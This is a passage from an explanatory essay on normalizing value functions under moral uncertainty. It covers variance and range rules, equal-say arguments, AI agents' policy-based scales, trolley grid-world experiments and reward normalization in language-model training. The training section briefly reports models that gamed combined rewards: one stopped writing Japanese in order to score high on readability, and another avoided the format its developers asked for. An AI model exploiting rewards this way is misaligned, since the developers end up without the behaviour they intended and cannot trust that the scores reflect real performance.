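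- Mean absolute difference: (1/*n*²) Σ Σ |*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)|, summed over all pairs of options *a* and *b*

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every theory a variance of 1. Statisticians do the same when they convert measurements to z-scores so they can compare quantities in different units.

Multiplying *u* by a positive number multiplies each of these measures by the same number, and adding a constant leaves them unchanged, so the arbitrary unit cancels. If a theory is indifferent between all the options, its spread is zero and the rules leave its function unchanged. This does no harm, because such a theory cannot affect the choice. All six rules depend on how far apart a theory places the options. As Carr points out in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, a theory that only ranks options cannot enter a weighted average.

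The formulas count every option equally. More generally, the agent measures the spread over a *reference distribution*, a set of options with weights, and the choice of distribution can change the result.

Max-mean and mean-min entered the debate as objections to the range rule. Amartya Sen observed that one could just as well give each person's worst alternative the value 0 and make the values of all the alternatives add up to 1. With a fixed number of alternatives, this is the same as equalizing the distance from the mean to the minimum. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, also called Lockhart's rule arbitrary and asked why one shouldn't equalize the distance from the mean to the maximum instead. Lockhart had anticipated the charge and compared his principle to an election in which every qualified voter's ballot counts equally, however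 strongly the voter feels. The comparison supports equal treatment in general, but Sen's and Sepielli's alternatives also apply the same formula to every theory.

### A hundred options

The table shows how the rules differ by applying all six measures to four theories about the same 100 options. The *split* theory resembles a ban on lying, with half the options permitted and half forbidden. The *outlier* theory resembles Sophie's utilitarianism, with one very good option, one very bad one and 98 in the middle.

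| Theory and the values it gives | Range | Max-mean | Mean-min | Standard deviation | Mean absolute deviation from the median | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split: 50 options at 0, 50 at 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Outlier: 1 at 0, 98 at 0.5, 1 at 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Mostly good: 1 at 0, 99 at 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
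| Mostly bad: 99 at 0, 1 at 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The mostly good and mostly bad theories are mirror images, so a fair rule should presumably give them the same weight. Max-mean divides the mostly good theory's utilities by 0.01 and the mostly bad one's by 0.99, so a one-unit difference counts 99 times as much under the mostly good theory. Mean-min does the reverse. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject both rules because they see no reason to treat rare, extremely good options differently from rare, extremely bad ones.

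Range normalization handles the mirror images correctly but gives the split and outlier theories the same weight. Two options drawn at random have a 50% chance of differing by the full range under the split theory, but only a 4% chance of differing at all under the outlier theory. Dividing by the standard deviation compensates for this by multiplying the split theory's values by 2 and the outlier theory's by about 14, which increases the outlier theory's relative weight about sevenfold. If the agent has equal credence in the two theories, the outlier theory's loudness rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

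The other two measures give the outlier theory much more weight: about 25 times its weight under range normalization with the mean absolute difference, and 50 times with the mean absolute deviation from the median. Suppose an agent must choose between two options. The first is permitted under the split theory and middling under the outlier theory. The second is forbidden under the split theory and the best option under the outlier theory. The forbidden option wins if the agent's credence in the outlier theory is above 67% with range normalization, 22% with variance, 7% with the mean absolute difference and 4% with the mean absolute deviation from the median.

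MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that examples like these count against range, max-mean and mean-min, but they are unsure which of the three remaining rules gives the right weights. Variance and the mean absolute difference give very similar results in the examples they draw, but differ by a factor of more than three with these 100 options.

Variance normalization does not guarantee that Sophie may lie. Suppose that half the options in the reference distribution break the ban, so the ban's standard deviation is 0.5, and let *σ* be the standard deviation of the utilitarian values, measured in lives. At 1% credence in the ban, she should lie if it would save more than about *σ*/50 people. She should therefore lie to save a family of four only if *σ* is below about 200. But variance squares each deviation, so extreme options strongly influence it. The ten-billion-life extremes bring *σ*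 to about 200 even if they make up just one part in 2.5 quadrillion of the reference distribution, and if they are any more common, she may not lie. The mean absolute deviation from the median does not square deviations, so under that rule the extremes alone would rule out the lie only if they made up more than about one part in 50 million.

Variance normalization can also handle some theories that have no best or worst option, which range normalization cannot. On total utilitarianism without limits, for example, adding another happy life always makes the world better. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that the values of such a theory can still have a finite variance if extreme values become rare quickly enough. Otherwise, the variance is infinite and variance normalization fails too.

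### Equal say as distance from indifference

To choose between the rules on principle, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord appeal to *equal say*, the idea that theories in which an agent has equal credence should have equal influence on the agent's decisions. They want a method that is neutral about which moral theory is correct. If an agent is very confident in a theory, whatever its content, the method should not generally recommend actions that are very bad according to that theory. Range normalization violates this requirement in Sophie's case. Ecoffet and Lehman adopt a similar principle, which they call proportional say, for agents that learn from rewards.

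Giving theories equal say requires a measure of their influence. A theory that is indifferent between all options has no influence, and multiplying any theory's utility function by a very small number brings it close to indifference. One can therefore measure a theory's influence by the distance between its function and the nearest indifferent one. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, compared this distance to credit. Every function starts at indifference, moving it away uses credit, and equal say means giving every theory the same amount of credit.

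With two options, each theory can be drawn as a point on a graph, with its value for option A on the horizontal axis and its value for option B on the vertical axis. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord plot three theories, at (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1). Functions that are indifferent between the options lie on the diagonal line where the two values are equal. The three theories are about 3.5, 0.7 and 2.1 units from that line, so dividing each function by its own distance puts all three at a distance of 1.

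With *n* options, each theory is a point in *n*-dimensional space. The indifferent function nearest to *u* gives every option the mean value *μ*, and its distance from *u* is

√[Σ (*u*(*a*) − *μ*)²] = √*n* · *σ*

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe the distance as equal to the standard deviation, which leaves out the factor √*n*. The omission does not affect their argument. The factor is the same for every theory, so equalizing the distances also equalizes the standard deviations, as variance normalization requires.

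This derivation uses ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Other measures of distance lead to other rules. *Taxicab distance* adds the absolute differences in each coordinate, while *maximum distance* counts only the largest of these differences. The table applies all three to the split and outlier theories.

| Measure of distance | Value that the nearest indifferent function gives every option | Distance of the split theory | Distance of the outlier theory | Resulting rule |
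|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Mean | 5 | 0.71 | Variance |
| Taxicab | Median | 50 | 1 | Mean absolute deviation from the median |
| Maximum | Midpoint between the highest and lowest values | 0.5 | 0.5 | Range |

These three belong to an infinite family of distance measures, with taxicab and maximum distance at the two ends. No member of the family leads to max-mean or mean-min. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord favor Euclidean distance because it is the only member that treats all directions in the space alike, so rotating the space leaves distances unchanged. But a rotation mixes the values of different options, and it is hard to see what moral significance that could have. They acknowledge that Euclidean distance is not obviously the right choice and that this argument does not establish variance normalization by itself. MacAskill conceded in 2014 that taxicab distance is intuitive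 too.

With only two options, the rules all favor the same one. Each of the six measures of spread is proportional to the gap between the two values, so every rule gives all the theories the same gap and favors the option with more credence behind it.

### Equal say as voting power

The second argument uses the concept of *voting power* from the theory of elections. A person's voting power is the probability that their vote would decide the result if every combination of other people's votes were equally likely. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord apply this to theories by imagining an agent whose other credences are completely unknown. They add a very small amount of credence in one theory and ask how likely this is to change the agent's choice.

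Suppose option *b* leads option *a* in the agent's existing weighted sum, but the new theory ranks *a* above *b* by a difference *d*. Adding a small credence *p* in the theory raises *a* relative to *b* by about *pd*, so it reverses the ranking only if *b*'s lead is smaller than that. When *p* is very small, the probability that the lead is this narrow is proportional to *pd*. Doubling the difference a theory assigns to two options therefore doubles the chance that it changes their order. Cases where the addition changes the order of three or more options at once are too rare to matter. Averaged over all pairs of options, a theory's voting power is proportional to the mean absolute difference between the values it assigns them, so equal voting power requires normalizing by that measure.

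This version counts only how often a theory changes the decision. But for a utilitarian, changing a decision about pricking someone with a pin matters much less than changing one about letting a million people die. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore prefer to measure how much a small increase in credence in a theory improves the agent's expected choice according to that theory. The probability of reversing the choice between two options is proportional to *d*, and the improvement is also *d*, so the expected improvement is proportional to *d*². The average of *d*² over all pairs of options is twice the variance, so equalizing the expected improvement across theories leads to variance normalization.

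This second version compares the size of an improvement under one theory with the size of an improvement under another, so it seems to need a common unit before there is one. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord solve this by requiring the agent to measure the improvements on the same normalized scale that it uses to make decisions. Multiplying a theory's function by *k* multiplies its expected improvement by *k*², so only one value of *k* gives each theory the required amount, and that value is proportional to 1/*σ*. The solution is consistent, but the improvements are equal only in units that the rule creates, so their equality is not independent evidence that a unit of one normalized theory is worth a unit of another.

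Both versions also depend on assumptions about what the imagined agent doesn't know. Before the addition, no option is more likely than any other to be ahead, and whether an option is available does not depend on which others are. Real agents know more than this. Sophie, for example, knows that 99% of her credence is in utilitarianism and that her choice is between lying and telling the truth. Theories have equal voting power only on average over many possible states of opinion, so one theory can have much more or much less influence than another on a particular agent's decisions.

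MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively conclude that variance normalization is the best of the statistical rules. It is the only one that both arguments can support, and it follows from what they consider the most natural version of each. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each argument reaches variance only after a choice that introduces squares. The first uses Euclidean distance, and the second counts the size of each improvement as well as its probability. Other choices lead to range, the mean absolute deviation from the median or the mean absolute difference, and these rules differ by a factor of up to 50 in the weight they give the outlier theory relative to the split theory. The principle of equal say rules out some normalizations, but it does not determine a scale without a definition of influence.

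### Whether a theory can be treated unfairly

Some philosophers reject equal say altogether. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord credit Sepielli with the objection that fairness concerns how to treat people, and that one cannot be unfair to a theory. Someone who calls an agent unfair to Kantianism might mean that the agent's credence in it is too low. But if the credence is right and Kantianism still has little effect on the decision because it implies that little is at stake, there is nothing to correct. An agent should represent a theory's stakes as they are, because equalizing them conceals real differences.

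How much force this has depends on what normalization is for. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish three possible aims:

- to describe how theories actually compare
- to set the scales that an agent ought to use in making decisions, even if the theories actually compare differently
- to put theories on a common scale when there is no fact about how they compare

Normalization can serve the same aims when comparing people. One might believe that everyone's best and worst outcomes matter equally. One might believe that some people have much stronger preferences than others, but scale those preferences down so that one person with enormously strong preferences cannot dictate what everyone else gets. Or one might think that no comparison is correct and adopt a common scale as a reasonable basis for agreement.

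The objection is most damaging to the first aim. Even MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories actually compare, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord find rules of this kind implausible as accounts of actual comparisons. One reason for doubt is that every statistical rule cancels any constant that multiplies all of a theory's values. If one theory ranks everything as another does but gives every choice ten times the importance, all six rules give the two theories the same normalized function. Anyone who thinks that such theories can really differ must deny that normalization describes how they compare.

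With the second aim, the agent knowingly departs from the true scale. Suppose the charity director becomes certain that a human matters equally under equality and human priority. Sparing the 1,000 chickens then has 500 times the expected value of sparing the human. If the director normalizes over just these two options, they tie exactly, because each hypothesis has half the credence and the two favor different options. The director would be ignoring good information about the stakes. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that this might be worthwhile if the alternative is that theories with vanishingly small credence determine almost every decision.

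Equal say is easiest to defend when the theories really are incomparable, because equalizing their influence then hides no real difference in how much importance they generally attach to choices. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend variance normalization only in this situation, and use the theories' actual scales wherever they are comparable. Even then, the rule may cause problems when an agent makes several choices in a row. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that it can recommend a series that is worse in expectation according to every theory the agent takes seriously.

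Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, think normalization would discard something important. They describe a robot in a burning building that can either save one person it sees in the right room or break into the left room, where there is a 50% chance that four people are trapped. Their version of utilitarianism gives the left room −1 and the right room −2. Their version of deontology, an ethics of duties, gives the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000, because it requires the robot to rescue a person in immediate danger. The robot has only 1% credence in deontology, but the credence-weighted sums are about −101 for the left room and −12 for the right, so it goes right. Any of the six normalizations, applied to these two options, would send it left, because its credence in utilitarianism is 99%.

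Szabo and colleagues also want the robot to go left, but they think the difference in magnitude between the theories is real and that one can't simply normalize it away. They cite the absolute prohibition of torture in international law as an example of an obligation with this kind of force. They keep the numbers but replace the weighted sum with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values, such as choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted median. They assume that the theories already share a scale, which any further normalization would distort. Yet they describe the deontological numbers as a proxy for the force of the robot's obligations. If nothing makes −10,000 a more accurate proxy than −10, the two theories do not yet share a scale, and the robot's designers still have to choose one.

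## Simulated trolley problems: which options the variance is measured over

A theory's variance is undefined without a reference distribution, the weighted set of options over which it is measured. Sophie's choice at the door depends heavily on this distribution. If it contains only her two options, lying and telling the truth, the gap between them is equally large under both theories after normalization, so she should lie because she has 99% credence in utilitarianism. If it contains every option she might ever face, rare options affecting billions of lives can shrink the normalized utilitarian value of saving her family so much that she has to tell the truth.

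A *narrow* rule measures the spread across the options the agent currently faces, while a *broad* rule measures it across all the sets of options the agent might face, weighted by how likely each set is. The terms come from Amartya Sen. Lockhart's original range rule was narrow, because it gave every theory the same maximum and minimum value in each situation separately.

### One menu or all of them

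Narrow rules are easy to apply because the agent needs to evaluate only the options available in the current decision. But they ignore differences in stakes between decisions. Suppose Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in the ban on lying. Under a narrow rule, she should lie to save her family. She should also lie to a host about a burnt dinner if that would cause slightly more happiness than the truth, because only her credences determine the choice in both cases. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* treats this as the most important reason to prefer broad rules, because some decisions clearly have higher stakes for a theory than others.

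Narrow rules can also lead an agent to make cyclical choices. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove this with three theories, R, S and T, and three options.

| Option | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) | Credence-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

If the agent can choose only between A and B, it chooses B, because R and T favor B and together have 70% of the credence. Between B and C, it chooses C, because R and S favor C and also have 70%. Between C and A, it chooses A, because S and T favor A and have 60%. If the agent paid a little for each swap, it could go from A to B to C and back to A, and end with less money.

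Measuring the spread over all three options removes the cycle. Each theory then assigns the values 0, 1 and 2, so no rescaling is needed, and the weighted sums rank C above B and B above A. The two approaches rank A and C differently. R puts C two steps above A, while S and T each put A one step above C. A narrow rule counts all three gaps as equal, so it ignores the difference in size that puts C above A in the weighted sums.

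### What a broad rule requires

A broad rule needs a probability for every set of options the agent might face. The agent's current beliefs change as it learns and acts, so scales based on them would change too. An agent could then choose an option knowing that it would regret the choice once it had made it. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore use the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would assign before any evidence. They object to Sepielli's earlier suggestion of measuring variance over every conceivable option, because on many moral views an option's value depends on which alternatives are available, so an option considered by itself may not have a value.

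If two people have the same credences in the same theories but different priors about what they will face, a broad rule will give them different scales. Nobody knows their fundamental prior well enough to calculate a standard deviation from it. To find out how much a lie counts under the ban, Sophie would have to locate it, at least roughly, in the distribution of everything she might ever be able to do. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this. They say they are describing what makes a choice correct, and that how a person should try to make the choice is a separate question. That is a reasonable answer for a philosopher, but an engineer who builds the rule into a machine still has to choose a distribution.

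An agent cannot weight infinitely many separate options equally, because equal positive weights would add up to infinity and zero weights would add up to zero, so it has to treat some options as more likely than others. The proofs that support variance normalization assume that each menu is finite. The voting-power proof also assumes that the options can be numbered in a list, although MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suspect that it extends to larger sets.

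With unbounded functions, the choice of prior can matter a great deal. Suppose a theory values an option by the number of lives it saves, *N*, and the prior probability of an option that saves *N* lives is proportional to 1/*N*². Options that save many lives are rare, but the variance depends on *N*², so every value of *N* contributes about equally to the variance. If the agent ignores options that save more than a million lives, the standard deviation is about 780. If it ignores only those that save more than a trillion, the standard deviation is about 780,000, and the theory has a thousandth as much influence on any given choice as it had with the lower limit. With no limit, the standard deviation is infinite, and dividing by it would leave the theory with no influence. The variance is finite only if the probabilities fall faster than 1/*N*³.

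### An AI agent's policies as its options

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these rules with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, adapts them to AI agents in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. He takes the options to be the agent's possible policies, each of which specifies what the agent will do in every situation it might encounter. Each policy has an expected utility under each hypothesis, and the agent can normalize using the range, mean or variance of those expected utilities. An agent that normalizes once and then follows the best policy cannot have cyclic preferences, because it maximizes a single fixed function.

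Armstrong compares several rules, including these two:

- *Min-max* divides each function by the difference between the expected utility of its best policy and that of its worst. This is range normalization applied to policies.
- *Mean-max* divides by the difference between the best policy and a policy picked at random. This is the max-mean rule applied to policies.

He finds mean-max more appealing because an agent with one utility function is supposed to improve on random behavior, and he doesn't see why the worst possible policy should matter. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), he interprets both as prices, paid in utility from outside the decision. Under min-max, the unit is the most a maximizer of the function would pay to take control from an enemy trying to minimize it. Under mean-max, it is the most the maximizer would pay to take control from a random process.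 The mean absolute difference is also a price, the average for exchanging the worse of two random outcomes for the better. Variance does not have this interpretation because it depends on squared utilities.

The willingness-to-pay reading makes the units easier to understand, but it doesn't show that they are equal. Two maximizers might each give up their full range of utility for control, and one range might still matter more than the other.

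"A policy picked at random" is also badly defined. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) asks whether an agent acting at random produces random outputs or random outcomes. If typing "A" leads to one outcome and typing a longer string leads to another, random typing will produce the first much more often. It is also unclear whether two options, one leading to twenty further choices and the other to none, count as two or twenty-one.

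Duplicate options cause the same difficulty. Suppose an agent has two buttons and equal credence in two hypotheses. One hypothesis assigns utility 1 to the red button and 0 to the blue button, and the other assigns the reverse. Mean-max gives the hypotheses equal weight. Adding a second red button that does exactly what the first does raises the mean to 2/3 under the hypothesis that favors red, so the difference between its best and average options falls to 1/3. For the other hypothesis, the difference rises to 2/3. Mean-max divides each hypothesis's utilities by this difference, so red gets twice the weight of blue and the agent presses a red button. Of the rules Armstrong compares, only min-max is unaffected by duplicates.

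Variance has another weakness when the options are policies. Suppose a coin flip determines whether a factory's paperclip machine or its staple machine works today, and the AI can run the working machine or leave it idle. Running a machine is worth 1 under the hypothesis that its product is valuable. Across the four policies, both utility functions have a standard deviation of 0.25. Now suppose the order arrives in blue or black ink with equal probability whenever the staple machine works. The AI can let its action depend on the ink, so it has eight policies, including some that make staples only for blue orders. These intermediate policies reduce the staple function's standard deviation to 0.18 and raise its weight by 41%, even though the ink has no value under either hypothesis. Min-max and mean-max give the same scales with or without the ink. Armstrong considers this a serious problem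 for variance, because an agent using it could never safely ignore irrelevant details. He concludes that min-max, which he calls the "dumbest" of the rules, has the best formal properties.

### The random dictator

*Best utility normalisation method to date?* avoids counting policies by replacing the random policy with a *random dictator*, which picks one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its credence, and follows the policy that is best according to that hypothesis. Each utility function is then divided by the difference between its expected utility under its own best policy and under the random dictator. Duplicate buttons no longer affect the scales, and neither do policies that are bad under every hypothesis, because no dictator would choose them. The final choice can still be a compromise, since the random dictator only sets the scales and the agent then maximizes the weighted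 sum.

The repair counts credence twice. In the paperclip factory, with 60% credence in paperclips and 40% in staples, the random dictator makes 60 paperclips and 40 staples on average. The best policy for paperclips makes 40 more paperclips than this, and the best policy for staples makes 60 more staples. Dividing by these gaps makes a paperclip count for 1.5 times as much as a staple, and the AI's credences then multiply that by 1.5 again. The ratio of the weights is therefore 2.25, when the credences only support 1.5. At 90% and 10%, it would be 81 instead of 9. Armstrong notices the same effect when nine of ten equally probable hypotheses roughly agree, since each of the nine gets more weight because of the others. He suggests that some fixes are possible but finds that they make the scales jump as the credences change.

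A commenter on the earlier post proposed dropping hypothetical policies and scaling the hypotheses so that one extra dollar has the same value under each. This is closer to the decisions an agent faces, but it fails when a hypothesis has diminishing returns. The less the agent spends on such a hypothesis, the more an extra dollar is worth under it. The rule then scales the hypothesis down further, and the agent spends even less on it, reaching zero in the limit.

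### A scale that depends on capability

If the options are the policies an agent can carry out, the scale depends on what the agent can do. In the original factory, both functions have a range of 100 items. Suppose an upgrade lets the staple line make 10,000 staples in a shift. Min-max now divides the staple function by 10,000, so a paperclip goes from being worth 1.5 staples to being worth 150, even though neither the staples nor the probability that they matter has changed.

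Without normalization, the upgraded staple line would score 4,000 and the paperclip line 60, so the AI would choose staples merely because it had become better at making them. Min-max normalization avoids this by keeping the scores at 0.4 and 0.6. But the AI then gives up 10,000 staples for 100 paperclips, which is a mistake if a staple and a paperclip really deserve equal weight.

The protection also depends on whether the AI foresees the upgrade. If it knew from the beginning, its policies already included the upgrade. If the upgrade comes as a surprise, the AI can keep the old scales, in which case the staple line wins by 40 to 0.6, or it can measure again and regret trades it made the day before. Two AIs with identical beliefs about value but different abilities would also disagree about how to trade staples for paperclips.

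### Trolleys on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman were the first to apply variance normalization to agents that act over many time steps. They built small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit the people on the main track unless someone diverts it toward a bystander. The number of people on the main track, *X*, varies from 1 to 10. In the basic version, the agent moves one square at a time and can divert the trolley by stepping onto a switch before the trolley reaches a fork. Other versions add a large man the agent can push onto the track, a guard it must lie to before it can push the man, or a "doomsday" action that harms very many people.

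The agent has credence in two theories. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, so letting the trolley continue has a value of −*X* and diverting it has a value of −1. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so the same two options have values of 0 and −1. The designers fix the credences in advance.

Earlier work had not settled what variance means for an agent that makes many small choices. Ecoffet and Lehman define *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) as the total value that theory *i* can expect if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its usual policy. With *k* actions available, whose average value in state *s* is *μ*ᵢ(*s*), they use

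*σ*ᵢ² = average over states *s* of [(1/*k*) Σ (*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *μ*ᵢ(*s*))²]

The agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted sum of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) / *σ*ᵢ. Ecoffet and Lehman call this *variance voting*. It is a broad rule whose reference distribution consists of the states the agent actually visits, with every movement in a state counted equally. Even this distribution contains duplicates, because in a corner two of the agent's four movements run into walls and leave it where it is.

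The paper compares it with *Nash voting*, in which a separately trained subagent represents each theory. Each subagent gets the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions over an episode, and the agent takes the action with the largest credence-weighted vote total.

In the basic problem, Nash voting followed whichever theory had more credence, whatever the value of *X*. A subagent facing a single decision has no reason to save votes, so it uses its whole vote budget even if it barely prefers one outcome. When each episode contained two trolleys and the subagents did not know how many people the second would threaten, they began to save votes for more important decisions. Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes even in episodes with only one trolley.

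The version with the large man tests whether a voting rule can select a compromise. Pushing him harms one person, which is the best option for utilitarianism and the worst for the deontological theory. Doing nothing is the worst for utilitarianism and the best for the deontological theory whenever more than two people are on the main track. Diverting the trolley toward two bystanders ranks in between on both theories. Nash voting essentially never diverted the trolley, because the subagent with more credence could always impose its preferred option. Variance voting diverted it when the credences were fairly close, and did so more often as *X* rose.

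Adding the doomsday action exposed a weakness in variance voting. The action scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the deontological theory, so it is never the best option under either, but adding it often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The table shows the size of the effect in a simplified version with one decision per episode, each outcome counted once and *X* spread evenly from 1 to 10. Its values are the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent diverts the trolley.

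| People on the main track | Narrow variance rule | Broad variance rule | Broad variance rule with doomsday added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 50% | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 50% | 37% | 78% |

Under the narrow rule, the required credence in utilitarianism doesn't depend on the number of people at risk, while under the broad rule it falls as that number rises. Adding the doomsday option raises the utilitarian standard deviation from 2.6 to about 140 but the deontological one only from 0.5 to 4.5, so utilitarianism loses most of its influence over the trolley decision. Deleting options that every theory rejects would solve this example, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that favored doomsday, even with a tiny credence, would bring the option back. Adding doomsday did not affect Nash voting.

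Using visited states as the reference distribution also makes the scales and the policy depend on each other. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which the agent has equal credence in two theories that disagree about its first move. Either move leads to a state that raises the variance of the theory favoring that move, so the other theory then wins. A learning agent that always picks the top-scoring action would switch between the two moves forever, while choosing each move half the time would be stable.

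These experiments are mainly demonstrations. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, in worlds a few squares wide, and some of the Nash voting runs never converged. But the main weaknesses of the voting rules follow from how the rules are defined, so larger experiments would not remove them.

Later work on machine ethics has mostly pursued other questions. Szabo and colleagues assume that theories already share a scale, and Szabo and Modgil adjust the credences. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, observe that researchers who use reinforcement learning to build ethical agents typically overlook moral philosophy. They write that these researchers usually have people train the agent or give it feedback, without asking whether that information is suitable.

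### Dividing rewards in language-model training

Developers of language models have meanwhile adopted a narrow variance rule for practical reasons. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and each answer receives a reward. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each one and divides by the group's standard deviation:

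advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The model then becomes more likely to write answers with positive advantages and less likely to write those with negative ones. The reference distribution is the handful of answers to one prompt.

As with Sophie's two options, the division discards the stakes. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the rewards. Rewards of 0 and 1 therefore produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 100. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that the division also cancels the coefficient on an extra reward when that reward accounts for most of the spread in a group. Varying the coefficient tenfold made no consistent difference to the size of the training signal, and training collapsed every time. Making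 a reward small may therefore fail to reduce its influence.

Training often combines several rewards, for example for accuracy, format and length, and the developer can normalize before or after adding them. Adding first keeps their original scales, so the reward that varies most dominates. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for each reward's correlation with the combined advantage. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalizing each reward before adding makes both correlations 0.71, whatever the original scales.

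They also trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When they added the rewards before normalizing them, one model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. An AI judge preferred that model's translations to those of the untrained model only 36% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained with each reward normalized separately.

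*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason to normalize first. Suppose an answer can earn one point for accuracy and one for format, and the other answer in its group earns nothing. If the program adds the points before normalizing, the answer's advantage is 0.71 whether it earns one point or both. If the program normalizes first, earning both gives an advantage of 1.41. In training a small model to use software tools, normalizing first raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76% to 81%. Omitting the division, as some developers do, left accuracy at 29.3% and correct formatting at zero. By mid-2026, the TRL training library had a built-in setting for normalizing first, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

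Other results are less favorable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four attempts to normalize several rewards separately, none of which beat a simpler baseline. Some runs had technical faults, but the paper attributes two of the failures to minor rewards diluting the signal for correct answers. It recommends giving minor rewards only when the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues also found such conditions more reliable than weights, because models tended to optimize whichever reward was easier to earn. Halving the weight on a length limit barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit.

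Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that if the program adds the rewards before normalizing, the developer's weights apply to the original rewards. If it normalizes first, each weight is in effect divided by that reward's standard deviation on that prompt, so a reward that hardly varies among the answers counts for more. Adding first is right if the developer chose the rewards' scales deliberately, and normalizing first is safer if the scales are accidents of how someone built the scoring programs. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also describes normalizing rewards separately as an implicit way of weighting them.

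Normalizing first can reproduce the cycle among A, B and C. If three rewards score answers as theories R, S and T do, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and each group contains two answers, training will favor B over A, C over B and A over C. Larger groups make a cycle less likely because they preserve more information about how much the scores differ.

Equal scales do not guarantee equal influence either, because rewards can overlap. If format and length scores rise and fall together, whatever they share counts twice, much as nine similar hypotheses reinforced one another under the random dictator. Olaleye and colleagues removed the correlations between rewards before adding them, and also normalized over larger batches of answers. In all ten comparisons with three or four rewards, this method earned more reward in training than normalizing each reward separately, but it did not improve accuracy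 on new problems. In a mathematics task where two rewards were nearly identical, the correction gave one of them a negative weight. The model learned to avoid the format its developers had asked for, and its format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

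## A robot learning from imperfect choices: how an assumed error rate sets the scale of rewards

Many of the rewards developers use to train AI systems have to come from people's choices. An AI that learns this way faces the same difficulty as the factory AI watching its owner. If the owner always picks the better option, the choices fit a utility function and ten times that function equally well. Real people sometimes pick the worse option, and they do so less often when the difference between the options is large. Their mistakes therefore contain information about the size of differences, but an AI can use it only by assuming how error-prone people are. That assumption sets the scale of every reward function the AI considers.

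### From choices to rewards

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an AI watches someone act and infers which reward function the person is pursuing. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the Bayesian version. The AI starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function *r* and a model of how a person with that reward function would behave. After watching some choices, it updates by Bayes' theorem:

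P(*r* | choices) ∝ P(*r*) · P(choices | *r*)

Each candidate is a value hypothesis, and its updated probability is the AI's credence in it.

The usual model of behavior is *noisy rationality*, on which people pick better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing option *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(β · *r*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β · *r*(*b*))

where the sum runs over all the available options *b*. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is best. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person becomes certain to choose the best option. When a task has many steps, *r*(*a*) stands for the total reward the person can expect after taking action *a*.

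With two options, the formula becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Developers of language models commonly use this form. They show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and fit a reward function that predicts the preferences.

Suppose a person picks A over B 88% of the time. The odds are 0.88 to 0.12, or about 7.3 to 1. Under the model, the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 2, equals β times the reward gap. A's reward therefore exceeds B's by about 2 units if β is 1, and by about 20 if β is 0.1. Observing more choices between A and B can't show which gap is correct, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the gap.

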